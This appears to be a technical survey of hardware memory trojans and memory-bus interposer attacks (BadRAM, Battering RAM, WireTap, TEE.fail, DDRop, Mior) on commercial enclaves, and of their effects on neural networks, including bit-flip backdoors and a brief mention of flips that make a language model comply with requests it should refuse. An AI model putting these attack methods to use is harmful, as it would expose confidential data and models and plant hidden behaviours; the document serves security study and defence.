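How reliably tampering is detected depends on the length of the tag, because a trojan can guess. Client SGX has 56-bit tags, and each wrong guess forces a restart. Gueron calculates that a correct guess would take about 2 million years on average, even if the attacker could try again every millisecond. Tags on Intel's newer servers have 28 or 29 bits (Intel's paper gives both figures). At one guess per millisecond, guessing a 28-bit tag would take about three days on average. But starting a confidential virtual machine takes much longer than a millisecond, and at one guess per minute the average rises to about 500 years.

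### Before or after the encryption engine

The table applies to a trojan that has access to ciphertext. A trojan placed before the encryption engine works on plaintext, so none of these protections stops it, and the 2019 design of Zhao and colleagues could be used there unchanged. A server processor's large caches might still hinder it, since they absorb much of the traffic that the trojan uses to find the picture.

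The same trojan placed after the encryption engine could not recognise its trigger, because AES encrypts identical pieces of the fractal to unrelated ciphertext when they are stored at different addresses. Two random pieces would match by chance about 4 times in 100 trillion, even if a match allows up to 4 of 64 pixels to differ. Any ciphertext the trojan set to zero would also decrypt to noise, and the 2020 version of the trojan could no longer insert its adversarial patch.

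Other triggers would still work with encryption. A trojan can observe the sequence of addresses, count requests or wait for a certain time. AES-XTS also encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so a trojan could in principle react when someone submits the same picture several times in a row. None of the neural-network trojans described so far works like this.

A trojan on the bus is in the same position, but one inside a single memory chip can do less. In a module with eight chips, it handles only 2 of the 16 bytes in every AES block. Under AES-XTS, it can still spoil all 64 eight-bit weights in a line by flipping four bits, one in each block. But if it returns old bytes while the other seven chips return current ones, the block decrypts to noise, so a replay would need trojans in all eight chips.

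Server memory also stores an error-correcting code, which can often repair the errors of one faulty chip and would then undo the trojan's damage. The code offers little protection against a trojan on the bus, because it uses no secret key. A trojan that can read the whole line can therefore recompute the code to match the altered data.

### A trojan in the encryption engine itself

An attacker who can change the encryption circuit may not need to choose between its plaintext and encrypted sides. For *Attack on Memory Encryption in MPSoCs using HT-infected AES core* (2025), Das, Hasler and colleagues had a chip made with a trojan inside its AES circuit. The chip keeps programs apart by placing them on separate tiles, each behind a trusted unit that checks every communication. A malicious program sends the AES circuit data that trigger the trojan. The circuit then reveals one of the keys that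 AES derives from its secret key, from which the program can calculate the secret key. The trusted units don't stop this because the program makes only permitted requests.

The trojan increased the area of the AES circuit by 0.11 per cent, or about 100 square micrometres, and its power consumption by 0.07 per cent. This makes it about an eighth of the size of Zhao and colleagues' zeroing trojan, although their estimate was for a coarser manufacturing process.

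Das and colleagues report only these measurements of area and power as results. They describe decrypting outside memory as a scenario, and don't report doing it. Their AES circuit is also a separate accelerator that programs can call, whereas a server's encryption engine handles every memory request automatically. In a server, the key would presumably leave the chip disguised as ciphertext, so the attacker would also have to read the bus or find software with access to the ciphertext.

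The trigger would also have to be rarer. Das and colleagues calculate that the least likely of its three conditions holds about once in 43 million encryptions. A memory controller that moves 32 GB per second performs about 2 billion encryptions per second, so on random data the trojan would activate by accident many times a second, probably corrupting data each time.

Still, a leaked key would expose everything that the engine encrypts with it. Separate keys for encryption and for the MAC, as in client SGX, would limit the damage, because the attacker could read the data but not forge a tag.

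### Which enclaves have which protection

Vendors often say an enclave has integrity when they mean integrity against software attacks. The table below covers only what the hardware can detect when the attacker is on the memory bus.

| Design | Encryption | Detects altered data | Detects old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX (discontinued) | Counter mode | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX | AES-XTS | No | No |
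| Intel TDX, logical integrity | AES-XTS | No | No |
| Intel TDX, cryptographic integrity | AES-XTS | Yes, except replays | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AES with an address tweak | No | No |
| Arm TrustZone | Up to the chip maker | Up to the chip maker | Up to the chip maker |
| Arm CCA | Yes | Up to the chip maker | Up to the chip maker |
| Apple's Secure Enclave (A11, S4 and later) | AES with an address tweak | Yes | Yes |

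Client SGX has the strongest protection of the Intel designs, but only for a small amount of memory. By default it reserves 128 MB, of which 96 MB can hold data and most of the rest holds tags and version numbers. At one byte per weight, that is enough for the 62 million weights of AlexNet but not the 138 million of VGG16. *Securator* gives the limit in later versions as 256 MB, which is still far too small for a language model.

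Intel gave up this protection to make enclaves larger. Johnson and colleagues explain that checking version numbers required extra memory accesses, which slowed programs down, and that storing the numbers for a large memory would take up too much space. Without the protection, a processor can have 512 GB of enclave memory, according to Intel's support pages. *SecScale* (2024) notes that the change makes replay attacks possible again. When Johnson and colleagues introduced the design, their comparison already listed "No" for integrity and for replay protection against hardware attacks.

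TDX has two modes, and the default is logical integrity mode. In this mode, each line of memory carries a mark showing whether a protected virtual machine wrote it. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the mark changes, and the virtual machine gets an error at its next read. This works against software because software has to go through the processor. A trojan on the bus handles the line after the processor has set the mark, so Intel's table lists no integrity protection against physical attacks in this mode.

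Cryptographic integrity mode adds the 28- or 29-bit tag, which covers the ciphertext, the address and the mark. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores, and recommends it against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel rates the mode's integrity against physical attackers as only "partial" and says it has no replay protection. To show what this allows, De Meulemeester and colleagues forged the attestation of their own virtual machine, and they say the forgery works in this mode too.

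AMD's guarantee that a virtual machine reads back what it last wrote, or gets an error, covers attacks by the hypervisor. A presentation by AMD's Brijesh Singh limits the physical protection of SEV-SNP to "offline" attacks, such as reading the memory after switching the machine off. When researchers reported aliasing through the memory modules, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that this was outside the threat model and that it would not provide a mitigation. According to Luca Wilke's dissertation, Intel's SGX and TDX stop other software from reading an enclave's ciphertext, but the SEV-SNP systems it covers blocked only writing, so a malicious hypervisor could watch for repeated ciphertext without a device on the bus.

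Arm's designs are harder to classify because Arm licenses an architecture and other companies build the chips. TrustZone separates secure from ordinary memory by access control and doesn't require encryption. On a chip without encryption, a trojan on the bus can read plaintext, as in the 2019 design. The newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) requires protected memory to be encrypted, but protection against tampering and replay depends on the chip.

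The Secure Enclave in Apple's devices is a small separate processor that protects keys and biometric data. Apple encrypts its memory and adds a tag to each block. Since the A11 and S4 chips, the memory has also been protected against replay. After a failed check, the Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. From the A14 and M1 onwards, it has a second memory key for data shared with the Secure Neural Engine, which runs the neural networks for face recognition. These networks are small enough for full protection to be practical. Apple describes the anti-replay value as part of the tag and not of the encryption, so repeated ciphertext may still be visible on the bus.

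### Where the 2021 claim holds

Xu and colleagues claimed that someone could still insert a trojan between an enclave's trusted processor and its memory. A trojan could be placed there in every design in the table. But the trojan they cite has to read the picture, and it could do that from the bus only where the memory is unencrypted, as on some TrustZone chips.

A trojan on the memory bus can make a neural network in an enclave compute with wrong data on scalable SGX, TDX in its default mode, SEV-SNP, and CCA chips whose makers have added nothing beyond encryption. On TDX with cryptographic integrity, it can still do this by replaying old data or dropping writes. On client SGX and Apple's current Secure Enclave, it can watch the traffic and stop the machine, but it can't make the processor accept wrong data unless it guesses an authentication tag.

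When Xu and colleagues presented their survey in January 2021, the claim in this stronger sense was false for client SGX, which was still Intel's standard design. It was already true for AMD's earlier SEV, which had been on sale since 2017 and encrypted memory without protecting its integrity. In March 2021, Intel published its description of scalable SGX, and the claim also became true for Intel's server enclaves.

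## Have memory interposers defeated commercial enclaves?

Memory interposers have defeated commercial enclaves when the attacker has physical access to the machine and controls its host software. Between late 2024 and September 2026, researchers broke all three enclave designs that Intel and AMD offer for servers (scalable SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP), using parts that cost about $10 to $1,000. They mostly targeted attestation and debugging functions, because these give access to everything in an enclave, including any neural network it runs. None of them hid a device inside a chip, so the results are only indirect evidence about trojans built in at the factory.

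| Attack | Year | Device | Missing guarantee | Enclaves affected | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| BadRAM | 2024 | False data on the memory module | Integrity and freshness | Mainly SEV-SNP | about $10 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Active interposer, DDR4 | Integrity and freshness | Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP | under $50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | Passive interposer, DDR4 | Encryption that hides repeated data | Scalable SGX | under $1,000 |
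| TEE.fail | 2025 | Passive interposer, DDR5 | Encryption that hides repeated data | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | Active interposer, DDR5 | Freshness | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 |

### False data on the memory module

When a server starts, it reads a small configuration chip on each memory module to learn the module's size. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) put false data on this chip in *BadRAM*. Heise's *BadRAM* notes that the technique behind the chip is about 30 years old and that PC makers often implement it insecurely.

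The false data create aliases. If a 32 GB module reports 64 GB, the processor uses one more address bit than the module can handle. The module ignores that bit, so every location in it has two addresses. SEV-SNP decides who may use a page by looking up its address in the Reverse Map Table, which records each page's owner. The table blocks the hypervisor from a confidential virtual machine's page at its proper address, but at the second address the same page appears to be spare memory that the hypervisor may read and write.

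The hypervisor finds only ciphertext there, but it can save that ciphertext and put it back later. CyberInsider reports that attackers could use this to replay or tamper with encrypted data and to get past SEV-SNP's attestation, so a customer would accept an altered virtual machine as genuine. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and one opportunity to change the data on the module's configuration chip. Software alone can make that change if the manufacturer left the chip unlocked.

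According to Heise, the attack mainly affects AMD's server processors. Intel's earlier precautions probably explain the difference. Besides the start-up check for aliases, Johnson and colleagues describe a marker bit that scalable SGX stores with every line of memory. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line through an alias, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

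AMD responded with its start-up check for aliases. The check works against BadRAM because the false data create the aliases as soon as the machine starts, before the firmware looks for them.

### Aliases that appear after start-up

Battering RAM gets past the start-up check with an interposer that behaves normally until the check is over. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the interposer for DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. The attacker needs physical access to the motherboard and privileged access to the host software. SecurityWeek reports that software or firmware updates cannot fix the problem.

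The attack does more damage to scalable SGX than to SEV-SNP. Intel's marker bit doesn't distinguish between enclaves, and all SGX enclaves on a machine share a key, so an alias from the attacker's enclave to a victim's gives access to the victim's data in plaintext. Intel confirms that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that an attacker can use this access against SGX's attestation keys. Under SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own key, so an alias gives the attacker ciphertext to replay or corrupt. AMD still accepts that the method could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of protected virtual machines.

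Intel's advice to use cryptographic integrity mode against aliasing doesn't help owners of the affected machines unless they buy a new server. Battering RAM was specific to third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes, and Intel offers the mode only on newer processors, which use DDR5. DDR5's new format for memory commands already makes this kind of aliasing impractical, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues.

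### Reading keys from repeated ciphertext

For the other two attacks of 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built passive interposers, which record traffic on the bus without changing the contents of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes the first attack, which extracted a key that SGX uses for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics.

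The attack uses the repeated ciphertext that AES-XTS produces. Software that signs attestation reports is unusually exposed to this attack. For each signature, the software generates a secret number and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by that number. To save time, it first calculates a table of small multiples of the point, then looks up one entry for each piece of the secret number in turn.

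With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. If the software copies each chosen entry to the same place in memory, someone watching the bus sees at most 16 different ciphertexts there, and their order reveals the secret number. Anyone with this number and the signature can calculate the signing key.

The leak here is in the stored data themselves. Programmers have long protected signing software by making its timing and sequence of memory addresses independent of the key, but that does not stop this leak.

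*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to DDR5. The equipment for watching the memory bus cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work's estimate. It could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires memory modules with at least 16 channels in total before it enables SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore modified the operating system's kernel to route the data they wanted through the channel they were watching. They also had to slow the memory bus down for their old equipment, and an alert operator might notice the slowdown. According to Schneier on Security, the attack takes three minutes.

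Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies all of an Intel processor's other attestation keys, for both SGX and TDX. They did this on a server that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date, so a customer would have had no warning. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked for software that ran without protection.

On AMD's newest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext from the bus. The result is narrower than the one for Intel, because the key belonged to a program inside the virtual machine. They do not report obtaining the key that AMD's security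 processor uses to sign attestation reports.

### A genuine graphics processor in another machine

Large neural networks mostly run on graphics processors, whose memory is usually inside the package and out of an interposer's reach. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the graphics processor, which produces its own attestation. TEE.fail bypassed this protection without touching the graphics processor.

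A customer who wants to use a protected language model has to check that the virtual machine is genuine and that a genuine graphics processor is attached to it. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to forge the evidence for the virtual machine. For the graphics processor, they took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. The combined check succeeded even though the workloads ran without an enclave.

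They demonstrated this on a language model front end and a host for programming notebooks, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. If an operator did this to a real service, users would send their prompts to an unprotected machine after a successful check. A developer who releases encrypted weights only to attested machines would lose them the same way.

This seems a more serious threat to a neural network than the memory trojans of 2019 and 2020, which could only make it give wrong answers. The attacker doesn't have to find a picture in the memory traffic or recognise a trigger, and the type of network makes no difference.

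### Writes that never arrive

DDRop is an active interposer for DDR5 that works at the memory's full speed, so the operator sees no slowdown. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call it the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks had only read data. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the parts cost $159 per system when building ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker has to visit the machine once to fit the board, and needs control of the BIOS (the start-up software) and of the operating system or hypervisor. After the visit, the attack runs entirely from software.

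The interposer can make the memory module discard a write from the processor and prevent the processor from detecting the loss. The old value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, because AES-XTS provides no freshness.

On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues applied this to page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations. Anyone able to edit these tables could point a virtual machine at somebody else's memory, so TDX encrypts them and lets only trusted firmware fill them in. The firmware starts each new table with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the old data stays in place, and the attacker can arrange for it to be data they chose, encrypted under the right key. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address. The researchers report that this step works every time.

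An attacker who reaches a victim's memory can't read it directly, because the victim's data is encrypted with a different key. But the attacker can garble the victim's debug setting until debugging happens to switch on, which takes two attempts on average. The hypervisor can then use the official debugging functions to copy the victim's memory in plaintext, and put the original ciphertext back. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change. If the victim were serving a neural network, the copy would include any weights in its memory.

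The researchers also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors, but they report forging attestation only for TDX. On both platforms, the attack works through interfaces that the hypervisor normally uses to move protected memory, so it doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

Intel had known about the weakness for years. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues listed attacks that the original SGX's encryption engine stopped, including one that changed a memory module's settings so that writes would not persist. Scalable SGX dropped the protection that had stopped this attack. In October 2025, Intel also acknowledged that the security company Fortanix had reported a potential attack requiring an interposer capable of replay.

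An attacker can exploit missing freshness without a device on the bus. *CacheWarp*, an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, used only software to discard changed data from the processor's cache before they reached memory, so the virtual machine continued with the old data.

### Does Intel's stronger mode stop DDRop?

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that cryptographic integrity mode prevents attackers from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the attestation of their own virtual machine.

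The difference comes from how the mode computes its tags. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that the processor calculates one tag, a MAC, for each 64-byte line when it writes the line, using the key assigned to that piece of memory. If the attacker's virtual machine overwrites the victim's debug setting, the new tag is computed with the attacker's key, so the check fails when the processor reads the line with the victim's key. The processor then either returns a fixed pattern or raises an error, so the attack can at most cause a crash.

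Only one encryption key is involved when attackers forge their own attestation. TDX measures a virtual machine's contents when it starts and stores the result in a control structure, encrypted under that virtual machine's key. The manipulated page table lets the attacker's virtual machine write to its own control structure and replace the measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor encrypts the forged value and gives it a correct tag because it handles this as an ordinary write. The trusted firmware then signs a report containing the forged measurement.

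Switching on the mode is still worthwhile for a customer whose virtual machine is already running, because it blocks the known route to that machine's memory. It gives little protection to someone who is about to send a model to a machine, relying on its attestation report. The mode doesn't prevent TEE.fail either, because adding a tag doesn't stop equal data from producing equal ciphertext.

### Do physical attacks count?

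Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 interposer attacks by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel declined to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap and Battering RAM. It said that AES-XTS was never meant to provide integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, citing its 2021 paper. It kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, for the same reason.

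The researchers object that memory encryption exists to resist physical attacks. Wilke says that access restrictions stop malicious software, while encryption stops physical attackers. *When Memory Lies*, a talk on BadRAM, describes these enclaves as "promising protections even against hardware attackers". De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, whose technicians have access to the racks. An attacker could also plant an interposer during shipping, or use a legal order to get access to the machine.

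Intel's own paper supports the researchers' view of what the encryption is for. Johnson and colleagues write that SGX relies on encryption only to protect code and data leaving the processor package, and that access controls separate enclaves from other software inside it. Such encryption is useful mainly against someone with access to the hardware. But Intel designed the newer encryption for the case of a thief who removes a memory module, and Johnson and colleagues make clear that it does not cover an attacker who can keep watching the bus.

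So the vendors can fairly say that they documented the limits, but that reply is less satisfactory for customers who bought the product to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues found many such customers among blockchain services, some of which let anyone join with a machine at home as long as it passes attestation. In those networks, the person with physical access may be the same person the enclave is supposed to keep out.

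If a hospital runs a diagnostic network in a public cloud, the enclave still protects its data from other customers and from remote intruders who have taken over the hypervisor, because neither can attach an interposer to the server. Separate software flaws could expose the data. The cloud provider has physical access to the server, so the hospital has to rely on guards, contracts and records of who entered the building for protection against the provider.

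### Other devices in the place of memory

Servers can also get extra memory through CXL, a standard for connecting memory and accelerators through expansion links. A CXL device has its own controller, which decides where each request goes, so a malicious device could create aliases without an interposer. In the University of Lübeck thesis *Analyzing the Security Implications of the CXL.mem Protocol*, Boje describes inducing such aliases in an experiment and discusses changing them at run time as a possible future attack. Boje distinguishes the thesis's test mode from a real attack.

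*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that needs no special hardware. While an AMD server starts up, the attack redirects the security processor's accesses from main memory to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card, which could satisfy the start-up checks by returning the values it received, while part of the real Reverse Map Table stayed uninitialised. The hypervisor could then switch on debugging for a confidential virtual machine and read and change its memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team made a malicious virtual machine's attestation describe a harmless one.

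Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and the team tested it on one processor model. AMD treated it as a flaw and lists a firmware fix, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a malicious BIOS. AMD also has a firmware fix for BadRAM but refused to address Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which suggests that it decides partly by whether firmware can stop an attack. AMD also has a principled reason to separate the two groups, because Mior runs entirely from software and BadRAM sometimes can.

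### From an interposer to a trojan built in at the factory

An interposer and a trojan on the bus handle the same signals, so if an external board can drop a write or redirect an address, a malicious circuit on the memory module or motherboard could in principle do the same. Encryption would not prevent this, because it leaves commands and addresses readable.

DDRop also makes it less reassuring that a trojan in a single memory chip can't replay a whole encrypted block. In server memory modules, commands and addresses usually pass through one shared chip before reaching the memory chips. A trojan in that shared chip could withhold a write command, so that all the memory chips kept their old contents. It would not have to store any old data itself. Nobody has demonstrated such a trojan.

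The passive attacks are harder to transfer to a hidden circuit. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded ciphertext with laboratory instruments outside the server and analysed it there. A hidden circuit would have to analyse the ciphertext itself or secretly send the recordings out, and either would make the circuit larger and easier to find.

A factory trojan would also lack control of the host software, which these attacks depend on. TEE.fail needed a modified kernel to steer the right data to the monitored channel. In DDRop, the attacker has to prepare the contents of memory and drop particular writes at the right moment. A memory chip supplier can't arrange any of this, because it doesn't know which customer will buy a module or what software will use it. The supplier would need an accomplice who controls the hypervisor.

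If that accomplice is the cloud operator, using a $159 interposer is much simpler than corrupting a chip factory. A built-in trojan makes more sense for somebody who can break into servers remotely but can't visit them. On every machine with the altered part, the intruder could activate the trojan with an agreed sequence of memory addresses and then proceed as in DDRop.

The interposer attacks do not show whether such a circuit could stay hidden. The researchers could switch their devices on when they were ready, and the boards did not have to fit inside a chip or pass a manufacturer's tests. A trojan needs a trigger that never occurs by accident on any machine it ends up in, because a server that loses writes at random will soon crash and attract attention. A trojan with no accomplice could still drop or garble data blindly, but the damage would depend on what the program does with the wrong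 values.

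## What does corrupted memory do to a neural network inside an enclave?

Nobody appears to have carried out a complete memory trojan or interposer attack on a neural network in an enclave. All conclusions about enclaves here are therefore inferred from attacks on unprotected machines and from arithmetic. An attacker who can write chosen values to memory could probably plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Random damage would mostly break the model or have no effect, while replaying old data could make an undamaged model answer the wrong question.

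Several experiments come close to testing what corrupted memory does to a neural network inside an enclave. *FINN-Tro* ran on a real board, but without an enclave. *HAMLOCK* allows for a trojan in the path to memory, but its attacker also edits the model's weights beforehand. TEE.fail can expose a model but does not change its answers. With DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues corrupted the memory of protected virtual machines, but they targeted control data. The missing experiment looks feasible, since DDRop can already drop selected writes on a running server.

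### Values the attacker can choose

An attacker can choose the new values if a trojan sits before the encryption engine, or if an attack gives write access to an enclave's plaintext, as Battering RAM did on scalable SGX. The attacker then has to know which values to change.

Flipping a few bits can ruin a classifier. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. They chose the 13 bits using gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the network's error, so the attacker needs a copy of the weights.

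Later attacks plant a backdoor instead. The network still labels ordinary pictures correctly, but gives the attacker's chosen label to pictures that contain a trigger pattern. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, did this with Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a DRAM chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Only certain bits in each chip are susceptible, so they first recorded which bits flipped in each 4,096-byte page. They then ranked the model's pages by how much the available flips would help the backdoor, and tried the 20 most promising places in memory for each. They kept a placement only if it made the backdoor more reliable without lowering normal accuracy too much.

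On three DDR4 modules from different makers, the networks gave the attacker's label to about 90 per cent of pictures with the trigger. With eight-bit weights, this took 70 to 86 bit flips in ResNet-20, a small classifier, and 201 to 434 in VGG-16. But the trigger was a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on pictures of only 32 by 32, and even without any flips it fooled ResNet-20 in 62 per cent of cases with eight-bit weights and 49 per cent with 32-bit weights. On a single memory module, the flips raised these rates to 95 and 90 per cent.

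In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) applied the same method to networks running on a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor. The attacker's program paused the victim twice during loading, once to move selected weights into susceptible memory and once to flip the bits. The pictures were again from CIFAR-10.

| Model | Weights | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Backdoor success |
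|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

Wang, Roy and Fei all worked on *ROBBIN* too, so these results extend the method to another kind of machine but do not confirm it independently. Normal accuracy falls by 0.5 to 11 points, and an owner who tests the running model on known pictures could notice the larger losses. Wang and colleagues also found that comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights with a stored one, just before the model processes the first picture, exposes the changes.

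Neither experiment involved an enclave. If AES-XTS encrypted the memory, the 70 bit flips in ResNet-20 would garble up to 70 blocks, replacing up to 1,120 weights with random values. The planned backdoor would then almost certainly not appear.

An attacker with plaintext access to an enclave would have an easier task than a Rowhammer attacker because they could change any bit, not only the susceptible ones. Roy and colleagues report that *ProFlip*, an earlier method that assumes any bit can be changed, needs only 12 flips to plant a backdoor in ResNet-20. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on language models, *PrisonBreak*, which uses at most 25 chosen flips to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.

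### Random values in sixteen-bit weights

When a trojan on the bus garbles a block under AES-XTS, the harm depends on how the model stores its numbers.

A block holds eight weights in bfloat16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the remaining digits. The exponent field runs from 0 to 255. A number has a magnitude of 1,024 or more when this field is at least 137, and the field's highest value, 255, stands for infinite or undefined numbers. With random bits, a weight stays below 1,024 with probability 137/256. The chance that at least one of the eight does not is therefore

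1 − (137/256)⁸ ≈ 99.3%

Weights in a trained network are usually well below 1, but in about half of garbled blocks, the largest weight exceeds 10³² or is infinite or undefined.

A weight that large overwhelms every other term in its sum. In a language model, the damage would probably spread to every later layer. Many of these models keep a running sum of their layers' outputs, and each layer divides this sum by its root mean square before using it. Squaring a number above about 2 × 10¹⁹ exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic and gives infinity, and dividing by infinity turns all the values into zeros. Since the huge number remains in the running sum, every later layer also receives zeros. The model then assigns every word the same probability, and the user would see gibberish. Software that limits extreme values would behave differently. A garbled block in the table of word representations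 would have no effect until the affected word came up.

Ponader, Kundu and Solihin (2020), in *MILR*, simulated heavy damage of this kind to three small image classifiers with 32-bit weights. In both of their CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the weights of any one layer with random values reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Ponader and colleagues also damaged scattered weights by inverting every bit in each one. This is less severe than real garbling, since inversion turns 0.02 into about −220, while random bits can produce values up to about 10³⁸.

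### Random values in eight-bit weights

Eight-bit weights limit the damage from a garbled block, because each of the block's 16 weights stays between −128 and 127 times a scale that the model stores separately. *SANAI* (2026) sets each output channel's scale from its largest weight, so a random weight is hardly ever larger than one the channel already contains. *SANAI* also reports that the most sensitive 1 per cent of ResNet-18's weights account for most of the potential damage. If these were spread evenly, about 15 per cent of garbled blocks would contain at least one.

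Abumandour and colleagues tested random bit flips in six convolutional networks and four language models with eight-bit weights. On most of the models, up to 64 flips left the median accuracy virtually unchanged. But these models also store a small share of their numbers at higher precision. In the convolutional networks these are mainly 32-bit biases, constants that a layer adds to its sums, and in the language models they include the weights of the normalisation steps. A single random flip among the higher-precision numbers of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a flip among its eight-bit weights.

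Garbling would presumably be worse than a single flip, because one block contains four 32-bit biases. In the example network from the start, each filter of the second convolution has 576 weights. The sum of 576 products of eight-bit numbers is at most about 9.4 million in magnitude, and a random 32-bit bias is larger than that 99.6 per cent of the time. Such a bias would outweigh the sum for any picture, so each of the four filters would almost always produce the same extreme value for every part of every picture.

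A trojan that garbles blocks blindly would seldom hit such numbers in a language model, because they occupy less than 0.04 per cent of the stored bits. The scales are a more common weak point. Abumandour and colleagues stored their language models in the Q8_0 format, which puts a 16-bit scale beside each group of 32 weights, so nearly half of all 16-byte blocks contain one. A random scale has about an even chance of being 1 or more, which is typically hundreds of times its proper value, and all 32 weights grow with it. Eight-bit weights are therefore much more vulnerable to garbled blocks than the single-flip tests suggest.

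A trojan on the bus could also cause more than a few dozen errors, by garbling thousands of blocks or by garbling the same block every time the chip reads it. If it garbles a feature map instead of weights, the damage affects only one answer, much like the damage from the zeroing payload of 2020.

### Why garbling breaks a model more easily than it steers one

A backdoor needs many bits to take particular values together, but a trojan that garbles blocks can choose only which blocks to garble, not their new values. Even the 12 bits in *ProFlip* would have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of all coming out right in one attempt. If they did, the other bits in the garbled blocks would still be random and could ruin the model. Garbling worked in DDRop because the attacker needed to change only one bit, the debug setting.

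An attacker who can query the model might still steer its output by trial and error. The attacker could garble a block, submit a picture containing the trigger, and keep the change if the score for the desired label rose. If it didn't, the trojan could put the old ciphertext back, which AES-XTS accepts. Eight-bit weights would suit this search, since most attempts would do little harm. Nobody seems to have tried it, and the trojan would have to take instructions from the attacker while the model was running.

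### A correct answer to the previous question

Dropped writes and replays mainly affect inputs and feature maps, because the enclave rarely overwrites its weights.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic network reads every scan from the same place in memory. Each scan is a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes 3,072 writes of 64 bytes. The enclave stores patient A's scan, and the network gives a score of 0.91 for a tumour. When the enclave stores patient B's scan, the interposer drops all 3,072 writes. With invented scores, the results look like this:

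| Patient | Writes | Scan in memory | Correct score | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Arrive | A | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| B | Dropped | A | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| C | Arrive | C | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The network scores the scan it read correctly, but the hospital records patient A's result for patient B. The weights are intact, so checking their hash would not detect the attack, and the score looks as plausible as any other. Two identical scores in a row might raise suspicion, but an attacker could avoid that by replaying a scan from earlier in the day, if the trojan had kept a copy of the scan's ciphertext.

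The attack works only if the network reads the scan from outside memory. A server's caches can easily hold the 192 KB scan, and a dropped write doesn't affect a scan that stays in the cache until the network reads it. So the scan must leave the cache first, either because other data push it out or because the attacker uses the host software to make the processor empty its caches. The attacker would not have to arrange this on a small accelerator that sends its data to memory immediately.

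Dropping only some of the writes would produce a picture with parts of both scans. A complete old feature map from patient A has the same effect as an old scan, leading to patient A's score, if each layer reads only the previous layer's output. Many networks also pass data around some layers, so the later layers would combine information from both patients. Software often reuses memory for several layers of the same network, in which case the old data would come from a different layer and be meaningless to the layer reading it.

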